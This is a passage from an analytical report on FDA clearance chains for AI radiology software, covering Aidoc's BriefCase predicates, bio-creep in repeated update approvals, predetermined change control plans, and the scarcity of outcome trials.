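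BriefCase then became the predicate for its own later versions. Aidoc described the version for neck fractures as "identical in all aspects" to the version for brain bleeds, apart from the images used in training, according to the Innolitics copy. A year later, it used the same sentence for the version that detects free gas in the abdomen, usually a sign of a perforated bowel, according to another Innolitics record. The rib fracture version also relied on the brain-bleed clearance, according to Shrestha. In between, Aidoc added a version for clots in the lung, which had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9% on 184 scans, according to Innolitics.

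| Cleared | Finding and submission | Predicate | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Brain bleed (K180647) | ContaCT | 198 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| May 2019 | Neck fracture (K190896) | Brain bleed | 186 | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| June 2020 | Free gas in the abdomen (K193298) | Brain bleed | 184 | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| April 2021 | Three or more rib fractures (K202992) | Brain bleed | 279 | 96.7% | 90.4% |
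| May 2025 | Aortic dissection, new version (K251406) | Aortic dissection, earlier version | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| January 2026 | Eleven findings (K252970) | Aortic dissection | 280 per finding | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |
| Early 2026 | Four more findings (K253578) | Aortic dissection | 280 per finding | 94.8–97.8% | 95.9–99.3% |

The percentages come from different sets of scans and different diseases, so the table is not a trend line.

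Three of the early products cite the same predicate, a brain-bleed program, which puts each of them only two steps from ContaCT. Chains this short show hardly any creep, but sharing a predicate creates a weakness that a long chain does not, because reviewers compared each new product with the brain-bleed program and had no reason under the equivalence test to compare it with the other alerts already arriving on the same radiologist's screen.

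They did know about other alerts. By June 2020 Aidoc was describing a filter in its summary that let a chest radiologist switch off stroke alerts and a brain specialist switch off lung clot alerts. In the rib fracture file, which Innolitics also holds, Aidoc wrote that its platform "harbors several triage algorithms", but the study in that file tested only the rib algorithm.

In the neck fracture summary, Aidoc put the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, at 47.2%. About half of the alerts would therefore be false, even though the software did not flag nearly nine in ten scans without a fracture, because fractures are uncommon among the people who get scanned. A radiologist can dismiss one false alert with a glance at a preview, but the time spent on false alerts grows as a hospital switches on more algorithms.

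### New versions under familiar names

In March 2022 BriefCase moved from CT to ordinary chest X-rays, where it flags collapsed lungs. Innolitics records a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 images. By then Aidoc had changed its benchmark for speed. In the first files it compared its alerts with the time radiologists took to open a scan. For the X-ray version it compared 13.1 seconds with the predicate's 13.8 seconds, so the file contains no new evidence that the alert saves radiologists time. Aidoc could reasonably answer that the delay before a radiologist opens a scan depends on the hospital's queue and has little to do with which disease the software looks for.

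The BriefCase name also came to cover a product that is not subject to the triage rules. An FDA record from November 2023 lists BriefCase-Quantification under the regulation for CT scanners.

Aidoc also replaced the algorithms behind existing alerts. The 2023 version of its rib fracture software had a sensitivity of 98.1% and a specificity of 93.1%, according to Innolitics. For the next version, cleared at the end of 2024, FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2024) reports 95.2% and 95.1% on 308 scans. The new version may miss slightly more fractures and raise fewer false alarms, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Aidoc had to beat fixed goals of 80% for sensitivity and specificity and 0.95 for the area under the curve (AUC), a measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. It did not have to show that the new version was as accurate as the previous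 one. Fixed goals prevent a series of small losses from taking accuracy below a set level, but they allow a product that starts well above that level to get worse. The same update widened the label from chest CT to any CT image that includes the ribs.

The most consequential update, in May 2025, concerned aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Aidoc wrote in the FDA summary that the new version differed from the old one mostly in "changes in algorithm training process" and in performance. In the comparison table, it described both algorithms identically, as artificial intelligence "with database of images", so a reader would take the update for routine maintenance.

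Seven months later, in its file for eleven new findings, Aidoc described the same aortic program as fine-tuned from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. It listed this as a similarity between the aortic program and the new product. The product line's biggest technical change therefore appeared in the public record as an adjustment to one familiar alert, which then served as the precedent for a much broader product. The 2024 rib fracture summary contains the same phrase about the training process, so the switch may have begun there.

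This sequence resembles the tactic that Lefkovich and Rothenberg warned of, in which a company seeks an intermediate clearance mainly to have something to cite, but there is no evidence that Aidoc planned it that way. FDA reviewers see the full submission and may have known exactly what had changed. A test on 509 scans, with three senior radiologists deciding the right answers, measures the performance of an aortic alert equally well whatever kind of network produces it. A foundation model mainly affects what the company can do next, because it makes adding a finding much cheaper.

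### Eleven findings in one submission

In August 2025 the FDA gave Aidoc's planned product a breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed the review of devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious disease. Aidoc said that its earlier products had expanded "one condition at a time", and that the designation allowed the agency to review more than ten indications together in one submission. The FDA cleared the product on 7 January 2026.

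The software checks scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for diverticulitis, abscesses, appendicitis, damaged or oxygen-starved bowel, kidney stones that block the urinary tract, obstructions of the small and large bowel, injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney, and pelvic fractures. The predicate checks scans taken with contrast dye for a torn aorta, while the new product also accepts scans without dye. In the FDA file, Aidoc argues that the products are equivalent because, although the conditions differ, each one is urgent, both products only notify, and neither takes any scan out of the normal queue.

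Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans, about half of them with the condition. The sets overlapped, so the study used 1,769 different scans from six American sites. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries. Small bowel obstruction had the lowest AUC, at 0.974, but its entire confidence interval was above the goal of 0.95. Averaged over the eleven findings, sensitivity was 97% and specificity 98%. Except on a few findings, these figures are better than those of any single-finding product in the table.

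Two weeks after the decision, Aidoc (2026) announced that it would combine the eleven new indications with three it already had in a single workflow. The clearance covers only the eleven, and the announcement does not describe a test of all fourteen together. The company also claimed roughly ten times fewer false alerts than the best single-condition products, but the FDA summary contains no such comparison. The share of healthy scans that triggered an alert was about 7% for Aidoc's own aortic program and averaged 2.4% for the new indications, a threefold improvement, though the two figures are for different diseases.

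Aidoc reports how often each alert misfires, such as the appendicitis alert on scans without appendicitis, but not how often a scan with none of the eleven conditions sets off at least one alert. Radiologists will use the alerts together, and false alarms from separate findings add up. The summary lists positive predictive value among the measures assessed but gives no values, whereas the summary for the aortic program gave 24.7%, or about one correct alert in four. Since many scans were used to test several findings, Aidoc probably has the data to calculate a combined figure, and the FDA may have seen one.

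A radiologist can read only one scan at a time, so every flagged scan that goes first makes the others wait, even though Aidoc stresses that its software never moves a scan down. This delay is negligible when the software flags one rare emergency, but it may not be when the software flags fourteen conditions, some of them common in an emergency department. A study that scores each finding separately cannot detect this effect. The only workflow measure in the file is time to notification, which averaged 45 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for the predicate. Aidoc called the two comparable, which is reasonable for a scan that might otherwise wait an hour.

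Shortly afterwards the FDA cleared four more findings on the same foundation model: collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, large aortic aneurysm, and a broken or dislocated shoulder. Aidoc again named the aortic program as the predicate, rather than the product with eleven findings, so the formal comparison was between four findings and one. No submission compares the fifteen new findings as a group, or all the alerts a hospital can now run side by side, with anything.

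The public files do not appear to have been closely edited. Aidoc ends both 2026 summaries by stating that the new product and its predicate look for "incidental pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung, but none of these products does. The same sentence appears in the summaries for rib fractures in 2024 and aortic dissection in 2025, so it is presumably left over from an older file. The error does not show that reviewers misunderstood what they were clearing, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of such documents.

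A defender of the FDA could point out that every new finding came with its own new test data, and that no algorithm relied on the brain-bleed program's accuracy results. The evidence also improved over time. The neck fracture summary does not identify who determined the correct answers, while the summaries from 2024 onwards refer to three senior board-certified radiologists. The 2026 files also break down the results by sex, scanner maker and slice thickness, or at least describe the mix in the test data. Hospitals gained a broader tool, and Heidi Beilis, a radiology executive at the WellSpan health system whom Aidoc quotes in its announcement, thinks a single workflow for many conditions could speed up diagnosis.

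The bundle may be an improvement on separate submissions. When Aidoc submitted one condition at a time, no reviewer had the complete set. In January 2026 one team had eleven findings in one file and could have asked how they work together. If radiologists read every scan in full and give each alert the attention it deserves, a product with eleven good alerts is equivalent to eleven good products. The disagreement is about whether radiologists do this once the alerts cover most of what could be urgent on a scan, and measuring accuracy on stored images cannot settle it.

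### Other routes: Clarius and the home urine test

The ultrasound company Clarius obtained clearance for AI software for the bladder, then the prostate, then the median nerve, which runs through the wrist. According to the submission numbers, it filed in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Shrestha describes each new version as a modest change from the one before. The prostate sits just below the bladder, but the median nerve software moved from the pelvis to the arm, and its comparison device was the prostate software rather than the original bladder software.

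Shrestha gives no test results for any of the three. Clarius is also an odd example of the two-step tactic, because it may not have needed the prostate as an intermediate step. If the software does the same kind of work in each organ, going directly from bladder to nerve would probably have scored near or below 40 points in Shrestha's scheme, and Shrestha advises a plain 510(k) for anything under 40. Clarius may just have released its products in that order.

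The phone app that reads urine test strips (K210069) moved testing from trained staff to patients. Its predicate was a laboratory analyser, where staff handle the sample and the machine controls the lighting. With the app, patients dip the strip and photograph it at home. Shrestha calls this the most audacious predicate argument in all the records. The app still requires a prescription, so a clinician decides who takes the test. Another company went further with a heart tracing device (K191406). The predicate's results went to a clinician for checking, but consumers can use the new device on their own. A reviewer would want to see how well ordinary people use such devices, because an accurate algorithm is of little use if the photograph is bad.

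These cases are all unusual. Shrestha picked the urine app and Clarius to show how far a predicate can stretch, and Aidoc says it has more cleared products than any rival in its category. The cases show that a company can get from one finding to twenty, or from a laboratory to a bathroom, through clearances that each look reasonable, but they don't show how many companies try. *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*, an entry in an independent database of clearances, lists 34 submissions and 34 clearances for Aidoc, but the files leave out refusals, so any company's record would look perfect. Almost all the test data come from stored scans, so the files also don't show whether patients were better or worse off at the end of a sequence of clearances than at the start.

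### One broad model, several narrow claims

Until recently, a company that wanted to add a finding to its label usually trained another algorithm. By 2026, several companies had a single broad model that could in principle detect many findings, and they had to decide how many to seek FDA clearance for. In *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025), Innolitics calls the approach it thinks the agency rewards "constrained shell, generalist core". The maker keeps the intended use narrow, limits what the software can output, and tests only what it claims. Innolitics expects many other companies to follow, and advises starting with triage because it doesn't involve making the diagnosis.

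DeepHealth took this approach with chest X-rays. In September 2026 it announced clearance of detection software that marks suspicious areas in four categories: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter), abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the pleural space around the lungs. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), DeepHealth designed the underlying foundation model to speed up the development of further findings, and customers in Europe already use the model on more than 2.8 million examinations a year. DeepHealth's software has fewer claims than Aidoc's, which has eleven, but a single category can cover several conditions. "Pleural space abnormalities", for example, includes collapsed lung.

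DeepHealth has also combined several functions in one device. About six weeks earlier, it received clearance for a breast ultrasound tool that finds lesions, characterises them and writes a report for the radiologist (Reuter, 2026, *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*). Aidoc's bundle, by contrast, applies one function to many findings.

A draft report on a whole examination would combine both kinds of breadth. Harrison.ai, whose exemption petition the FDA refused in April, announced in November 2026 that the agency had given a breakthrough designation to software that drafts such reports. The software works from the current and earlier images, the patient's history and previous reports, and the radiologist edits and approves the draft. Aidoc's X-ray reporting software and a generative model for chest X-rays had already received the designation (Hall,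 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*).

An FDA breakthrough designation is not a clearance and involves no finding that the device is safe, effective or equivalent to another device. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company states that the software is for investigational use only. The announcement also puts the share of breakthrough devices that ever reach the market at 16%, although two of Harrison.ai's four have done so.

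The evidence so far is promising but thin. In a pilot study, readers given a draft finished their reports in 49% less time (95% confidence interval, 43% to 54%). In an internal test across 14 serious findings, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. A reviewer would also want to know how often a draft omits something the radiologist would have caught alone, and whether the radiologist still catches it after reading the draft.

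The method behind Aidoc's clearance seems hard to extend to software that drafts reports. Aidoc could test eleven findings on 280 scans each because its software can raise only eleven kinds of alert. A draft report can mention anything visible on the image, and a list of 14 findings covers only part of that. If Shrestha's reading of the record is right, a type of claim with no precedent should have to go through De Novo, where the FDA would have to consider draft reporting directly and write special controls for it. But DeepHealth's ultrasound tool already writes reports about one organ, and a maker could try to cite it as a predicate for software that reports on other organs.

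## Statistical theory of repeated small approvals, and plans that approve changes in advance

When Aidoc updated its rib fracture alert at the end of 2024, the new version caught slightly fewer fractures in testing than the old one, though the difference was small enough to be chance. One such result means little, but a series of real losses, each too small for anyone to object to, can make a product much worse. Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep.

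The problem arises in non-inferiority trials. When an effective drug already exists, a company with a new one often tries to show only that it is not worse by more than a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Some margin is unavoidable because no trial is large enough to prove two drugs exactly equal, and a slightly weaker drug may be worth having if it is cheaper or easier to take. But if the second drug is a little worse than the first, and a third is tested only against the second, every trial can succeed while the treatment gets steadily weaker.

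Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same thing could happen to medical AI. The FDA had just proposed letting makers update such software without a new submission, under a protocol agreed in advance, but had not explained how to distinguish good updates from bad ones. Feng and colleagues thought the risk was higher than with drugs because companies can change software quickly and easily. They also noted that drug companies have sometimes changed products purely for financial gain, for example to extend a patent or to make the product harder for competitors to match.

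### When an update counts as acceptable

Feng and colleagues judge each version of a program only by its accuracy on chosen measures, called endpoints. For software that gives a yes-or-no answer, these are usually sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior to the reference version on every endpoint and superior on at least one. If the reference version has sensitivity S and specificity C, an update with sensitivity S′ and specificity C′ is acceptable when S′ ≥ S − ε, C′ ≥ C − ε, and at least one of S′ > S and C′ > C holds, where ε is the non-inferiority margin.

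The rule lets a maker trade a little sensitivity for some specificity, or the reverse. This is often sensible, but it causes trouble when done repeatedly. Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and the margin is 0.02. If each of five updates lowers sensitivity by 0.02 and raises specificity by 0.002, the program ends with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.91.

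| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the last version | Against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.900 | | |
| Update 1 | 0.88 | 0.902 | Pass | Pass |
| Update 2 | 0.86 | 0.904 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 3 | 0.84 | 0.906 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 4 | 0.82 | 0.908 | Pass | Fail |
| Update 5 | 0.80 | 0.910 | Pass | Fail |

The first version misses 100 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. The fifth update misses 200, but gives ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients without the disease. If every update had to pass a comparison with the first version, no version with a sensitivity below 0.88 could reach patients.

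The table uses true accuracies, which nobody knows exactly. In practice, a maker has to show on a sample of patients that any loss is smaller than the margin. A standard test at the 5% level passes an update that is worse by the full margin only about one time in twenty, so five such passes in a row would be extremely unlikely. But with enough test cases, an update that really loses half the margin will pass nearly every time, and ten of those updates also lower sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80. Larger studies therefore don't prevent bio-creep, because they make an update with a small real loss more likely to pass.

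The chance of approving a bad update also grows with the number of updates. Suppose a maker proposes 20 updates, all of them bad, and each faces an independent test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so at least one bad update gets through 64% of the time. Holding that overall chance to 5% would require cutting each test's error rate to about 0.26%, and good updates would then need much more data to pass.

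Real tests may not be independent, because a maker that reuses the same test scans can learn from each failure how to do better on those scans without the program improving on any others. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each update only on data that arrive after the maker has proposed it.

### Four policies in simulation

The policies that Feng and colleagues studied include two that a regulator might easily adopt. One compares each update with the first approved version, and the other with the latest approved version. Neither limits the errors that build up over a series of tests.

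A third policy limits the expected number of bad approvals. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved before it. An update therefore has to pass against every previously approved version, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. Each proposed update uses up some of the permitted error, and that share becomes available again once the update is far enough in the past. Otherwise, the permitted error would run out and almost no update could pass. In the simulations, the policy allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds of updates. For a maker that proposed one update a month, that would be at most one bad approval in about six years, on average.

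The fourth policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark, so a maker whose product improves is allowed more bad approvals. Feng and colleagues didn't divide by the number of approvals, because a maker could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

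They ran each policy 50 times on simulated software, with a margin of 0.05 on both endpoints. They designed the first simulation, which lasted 200 rounds, to cause bio-creep. Every proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one endpoint and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two endpoints switched roles with each update, so each pair of updates left both lower. The second simulation, which they considered more realistic, lasted 100 rounds. Proposals improved for the first 15 rounds, then got worse and better in alternating stretches of ten.

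| Policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: versions approved | Ups and downs: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Control the number of bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |
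| Control the rate of bad approvals | 1.9 | 77.7% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

The counts are averages and include the original version.

Comparison with the latest version failed in the first simulation, as the drug trials would suggest. Sensitivity and specificity each fell by seven points, although fewer than ten versions were approved in 200 rounds. In the second simulation, the same policy did best and comparison with the first version did badly. The original program was mediocre, so a version much worse than its predecessor could still outperform it, and comparison with the first version led to 43 approvals. This comparison is strict while the product performs about as well as the original, but lax once the product has improved a lot. The gap between the two policies depends partly on when the simulation stopped. Averaged over all 100 rounds, sensitivity was 76.6% under comparison with the first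 version and 79.1% under comparison with the latest.

The two policies that control errors did well both times, but caution costs something. In another simulation, the maker just retrained its program on a growing pile of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, and a program that never changed stayed at 57%. Over the whole run, sensitivity averaged 92% when every update went straight through, 84% under comparison with the latest version and 82.5% under the two stricter policies. Patients would have waited longer for the better program. Where every proposal was four points better than the version in use, the stricter policies again lagged by one or two points on average. (The text of the paper puts the gap between final versions at four points, but the table of results has them level.)

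The manufacturers were simulated, and one was designed to misbehave. The simulations show that bio-creep can happen under a reasonable-looking rule, but not how often real companies propose updates like these.

A chain of 510(k) clearances can resemble either simple policy, comparing each new version with the latest one or with the first, because the maker chooses the predicate. In 2024 the median predicate had been on the market for about two years, which is closer to comparison with the latest version. Aidoc cited its original brain-bleed program as the predicate for all its early neck, abdomen and rib alerts, which is closer to comparison with the first. Aidoc's fixed accuracy goals also set a minimum accuracy.

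### When the patients change

The guarantees behind the two stricter policies depend on patient data staying much the same, but the data can change when hospitals buy new scanners or a new treatment alters who gets scanned. Feng and colleagues tested this with updates that were worse on average than the version in use but sometimes looked better because their accuracy rose and fell over time. The policy that controls the number of bad approvals let some of these updates through. Under that policy, final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a program that never changed. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 69% and 71%, respectively.

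Feng (2020) proposed a method for such cases in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*. It starts with a range of approval strategies, from very cautious to very permissive. In each period it receives a batch of cases with confirmed answers, checks how well each strategy would have done, and gives the better ones more weight. It can also approve a blend of several versions rather than just one, much as an adaptive drug trial sends more patients to the treatment that is doing better.

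The software can also abstain, in which case a hospital doctor would read the scan without its help. Feng assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, on the same scale as the penalty for a wrong prediction. If patients change only by a limited amount from one period to the next, the software's average penalty never exceeds the penalty for abstaining plus a small margin. In simulations and on real data, the method approved updates quickly when conditions were stable and abstained more when they shifted.

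The guarantee is useful because a regulator could decide beforehand how bad the average may get. But the limit is the penalty set for abstaining, not the accuracy of the original product, so a very good program could get worse without exceeding it. The method also needs a correct answer for every case in each batch, which Feng concedes is not always easy to get. For a triage alert, someone would have to check the scans it did not flag.

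In 2019, Feng and colleagues doubted that any automatic rule could both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic protocol handling updates in between.

### From accuracy to scope

Feng and colleagues assume throughout that the software's intended use stays fixed. They prove that performance can drift through a series of reasonable approvals, but their results apply to drift in scope only by analogy.

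The analogy holds in that small changes add up, whether they are changes in sensitivity or in the kind of disease a device detects. But the same remedy doesn't work for both. A maker can test the fifth version of a fracture detector against the first on the same X-rays. It would not be useful to test whether Transpara, which looks for breast cancer, is non-inferior to the fracture detector it cited as a predicate, and no non-inferiority margin can be set for the difference between the two tasks.

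Adding findings can raise the chance that a patient sets off a false alert. Suppose a hospital runs alerts for 14 findings, each with a specificity of 98%, the average Aidoc reported for the eleven it added in January 2026. If the alerts make errors independently, the chance that a patient with none of the 14 conditions sets off no alerts is 0.98¹⁴, or about 75%. The patient therefore has about a 25% chance of at least one false alert, compared with 2% for a single alert.

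Real errors overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. Movement during the scan, a metal implant or surgical scars can cause several false alerts at once. Inflammation from a condition not on the list could set off the alerts for both appendicitis and an abscess. Alerts built on one foundation model are also likely to make some of the same errors. The share of healthy patients who get a false alert could range from 2%, if every error fell on the same patients, to 28%, if no two errors fell on the same patient. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of that range.

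When several alerts misfire on the same patients, fewer patients get a false alert, but the total number of false alerts stays the same. Fourteen alerts that each misfire on 2% of healthy patients produce 28 false alerts per 100 such patients. One older alert with a specificity of 93% would produce seven. Whether 28 is too many depends on how long a radiologist takes to dismiss a false alert and how many real emergencies the extra alerts catch.

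### What a change control plan contains

The protocols that the FDA proposed in 2019 became predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an FDA-approved plan. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how to write a plan. The agency issued a new edition under the same title in August 2025. That edition keeps the rule on predicates and still has six worked scenarios, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

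A plan has three parts. The first describes each change the maker intends to make, how often it expects to make it, and whether every hospital will get the same version or a version adapted to its own patients. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

The second part, the protocol for making and testing the changes, covers how the maker will collect data and keep the test cases away from developers, which parts of the software it will retrain, what results the new version must achieve, and how the maker will tell users about the update. If a version fails, the maker must record the failure and not release the change, unless it can trace the failure to something outside the plan.

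The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. Reviewers rarely get a combined assessment in an ordinary 510(k).

The FDA also recommends testing each updated version against both the original device and the last modified one. This guards against both failures in the simulations, where performance slid gradually if updates were compared with the latest version, and an old benchmark became too lax a standard. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker plans to retrain software that watches intensive care patients for signs of instability, so that it gives fewer false alarms. Its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's, however many updates there are. The FDA leaves most other statistical choices to the maker. It asks how the maker will prevent bias if it reuses test data, for instance,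 but it sets no limit on the chance of a bad update over the whole series.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, went through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same goals for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original device, and its accuracy in patient subgroups had to be non-inferior to that of the previous version. Keeping the goals fixed works like comparing the update with the first version. The subgroup check guards against an update that improves average performance but does worse for some patients.

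### What a plan may change

The FDA describes three kinds of change that may be suitable for approval in advance: retraining on new data of the same type to improve accuracy, accepting new inputs such as images from another manufacturer's scanner, and adapting the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, once the maker has enough data on that subgroup.

All changes must keep the device within its intended use. In general they should also stay within its indications, because the FDA thinks most changes of indication are too hard to judge in advance. It allows a few exceptions, such as naming an additional device that works with the software.

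One of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The plan lets the maker improve sensitivity and add more types of X-ray machine without a new submission. If the maker then retrains the software on the same images to find collapsed lungs as well, that function needs a new submission even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same, because accuracy doesn't settle whether the product may be used for a second purpose. By the same reasoning, the instability software needs a new submission if it turns out to predict instability before it begins, even though nobody intended it to.

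A PCCP is therefore poorly suited to the kind of growth in Aidoc's history. Any added finding would still need a 510(k), as Aidoc's did. A plan can extend a product's reach in smaller ways. In another example, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions starts with one camera and spreads to smartphones that meet a minimum specification. The maker may not switch to a heat-sensing camera or give the software to patients, because the plan covers neither change.

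Congress also addressed chains of devices in the U.S. Code, which allows only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan, to serve as a predicate. A maker therefore cannot update a product for three years under its plan and then use the updated version as the predicate for its next product. The FDA describes a way around this rule. If the maker submits the updated device in a new 510(k) and the FDA clears it, that version becomes an eligible predicate. The FDA does not intend to re-examine the earlier updates, but it asks for a summary of them, so a reviewer can at least see how much the product has changed.

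A company that departs significantly from its plan probably needs a new submission, and selling the device without one can lead to seizure or a court order. This gives companies some reason to promise only what they are sure they can do.

The European Union has a similar arrangement for AI. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale, unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. The Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

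### How often makers update, and how few use plans

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, counted updates made to AI devices before the FDA had authorised any plans for such devices under the new law. They grouped 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 into 416 distinct devices. A later authorisation counted as an update if it had the same manufacturer and product code as its predicate and both versions used AI.

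By that measure, 101 devices had at least one update, and the median gap between versions was 17 months. Makers reported retraining the model on new data for only six of them. One was Aidoc's rib fracture alert, for which Aidoc mentioned a larger data set but did not give its size. Another 55 devices gained a new or additional prediction task. FractureDetect, for example, expanded from the wrist to the ankle, elbow and other joints. In addition, 21 devices accepted new kinds of input and five were extended to new groups of patients. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies have a much stronger incentive to sell new features than to improve their existing models.

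Six is the minimum number of retrained devices, because another 22 reported an unexplained change to the model and companies do not have to submit minor retraining. Even so, the number of devices that gained a task was nine times the number that reported retraining. Most of the updates regulators saw between versions expanded a device's scope.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of retraining on models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from three American hospitals. A model trained at one hospital usually did worse at the others, with an AUC up to 0.18 lower. Retraining on 5,000 images from the new hospital raised the AUC there in every case, by 0.075 on average, but lowered it at the original hospital by 0.176 on average. The model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, for example, improved from 0.782 to 0.850 on images from the National Institutes of Health but dropped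 from 0.878 to 0.610 on images from Beth Israel Deaconess.

A maker that kept some of the old images in the training mix would probably lose less accuracy. The experiment still shows how an update can pass a properly run test that uses only the new hospital's images, yet harm patients elsewhere. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, accuracy at each hospital would have to be a separate endpoint. The experiment also supports the local updates that a PCCP permits, in which each hospital gets a version suited to its patients.

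Few makers of AI devices have used predetermined change control plans. In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, so the process seemed generally accessible. Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and say that the barriers have not been identified.

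Timing may be part of the explanation, because the FDA did not finish its guidance until December 2024, two-thirds of the way through the study period. The limits on what a plan may change could matter more. More than half of the updated devices that Wu and colleagues found had gained a prediction task, a change that generally requires going back to the FDA. If companies mostly want their devices to detect more findings, a quicker route to better accuracy on the existing ones is of limited use. The FDA nevertheless pointed makers to PCCPs in April 2026, when it refused to exempt radiology software from some submissions.

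Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public record disclosed about the 43 plans. It listed the planned changes for 90% of them, the protocol for making those changes for 83%, how users would hear about updates for 74%, and the assessment of benefits and risks for 72%. Where there was a plan for telling users, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 33% on a notice in the software. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions might not know that an alert has changed.

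If an updated product slowly gets worse, the FDA's records of harm are unlikely to show it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after sale, points out that nobody has to report a gradual loss of accuracy. A hospital may report an alert that crashes, but an alert that catches 86% of fractures instead of 88% looks the same on the screen.

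## Trials, recalls and use beyond the label

Clearance files record how far a device has moved from its predicate, but they end with the FDA's decision. There is much less evidence about what happened afterwards in hospitals and homes, including whether the change hurt anyone.

### Trials that follow patients

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected the trial registry numbers on the FDA's 510(k) pages, then looked for papers reporting those trials. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality" and "readmission".

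Researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered trials. Twelve trials had results in the registry and twelve had a peer-reviewed paper. Only three had a main outcome that directly matters to patients, such as death, stroke or the ability to live independently. Another 28 measured accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and three measured processes such as workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34. The researchers describe the trials as prospective, but their table classes four as retrospective.

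Researchers have found frequent changes of task along chains of clearances in radiology. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a trial, compared with 12 of 126 cardiovascular devices.

These figures are almost certainly too low. The FDA's page would usually omit a trial that a hospital began two years after clearance. Youssef and colleagues had found two randomised trials among just 98 radiology devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 AI devices and found clinical studies for about half. Around 2% of those studies, roughly ten, were randomised trials. The definition of a patient outcome is also strict. Stroke triage software is meant to get patients treated sooner, yet a trial whose main outcome was time to treatment would probably count as a study of process.

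Even if the true number of trials with patient outcomes were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still have none. Trials therefore cannot settle whether expansion by small steps has been safe. The most useful trial for that purpose would compare care with an expanded product against care with the narrower version, and Abulibdeh and colleagues describe none. The lack of trials is not evidence of harm. It also doesn't show that AI devices are worse tested than others, because the study had no comparison group and the 510(k) route seldom requires a trial for any device.

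### Recalls of AI devices

Because there are so few trials, researchers have turned to recalls, in which a maker corrects or removes a product that breaks the rules or could cause harm. The FDA puts the most dangerous cases in Class I, where using the product could well cause serious injury or death, and the least dangerous in Class III. Makers often carry out a software recall by issuing a patch.

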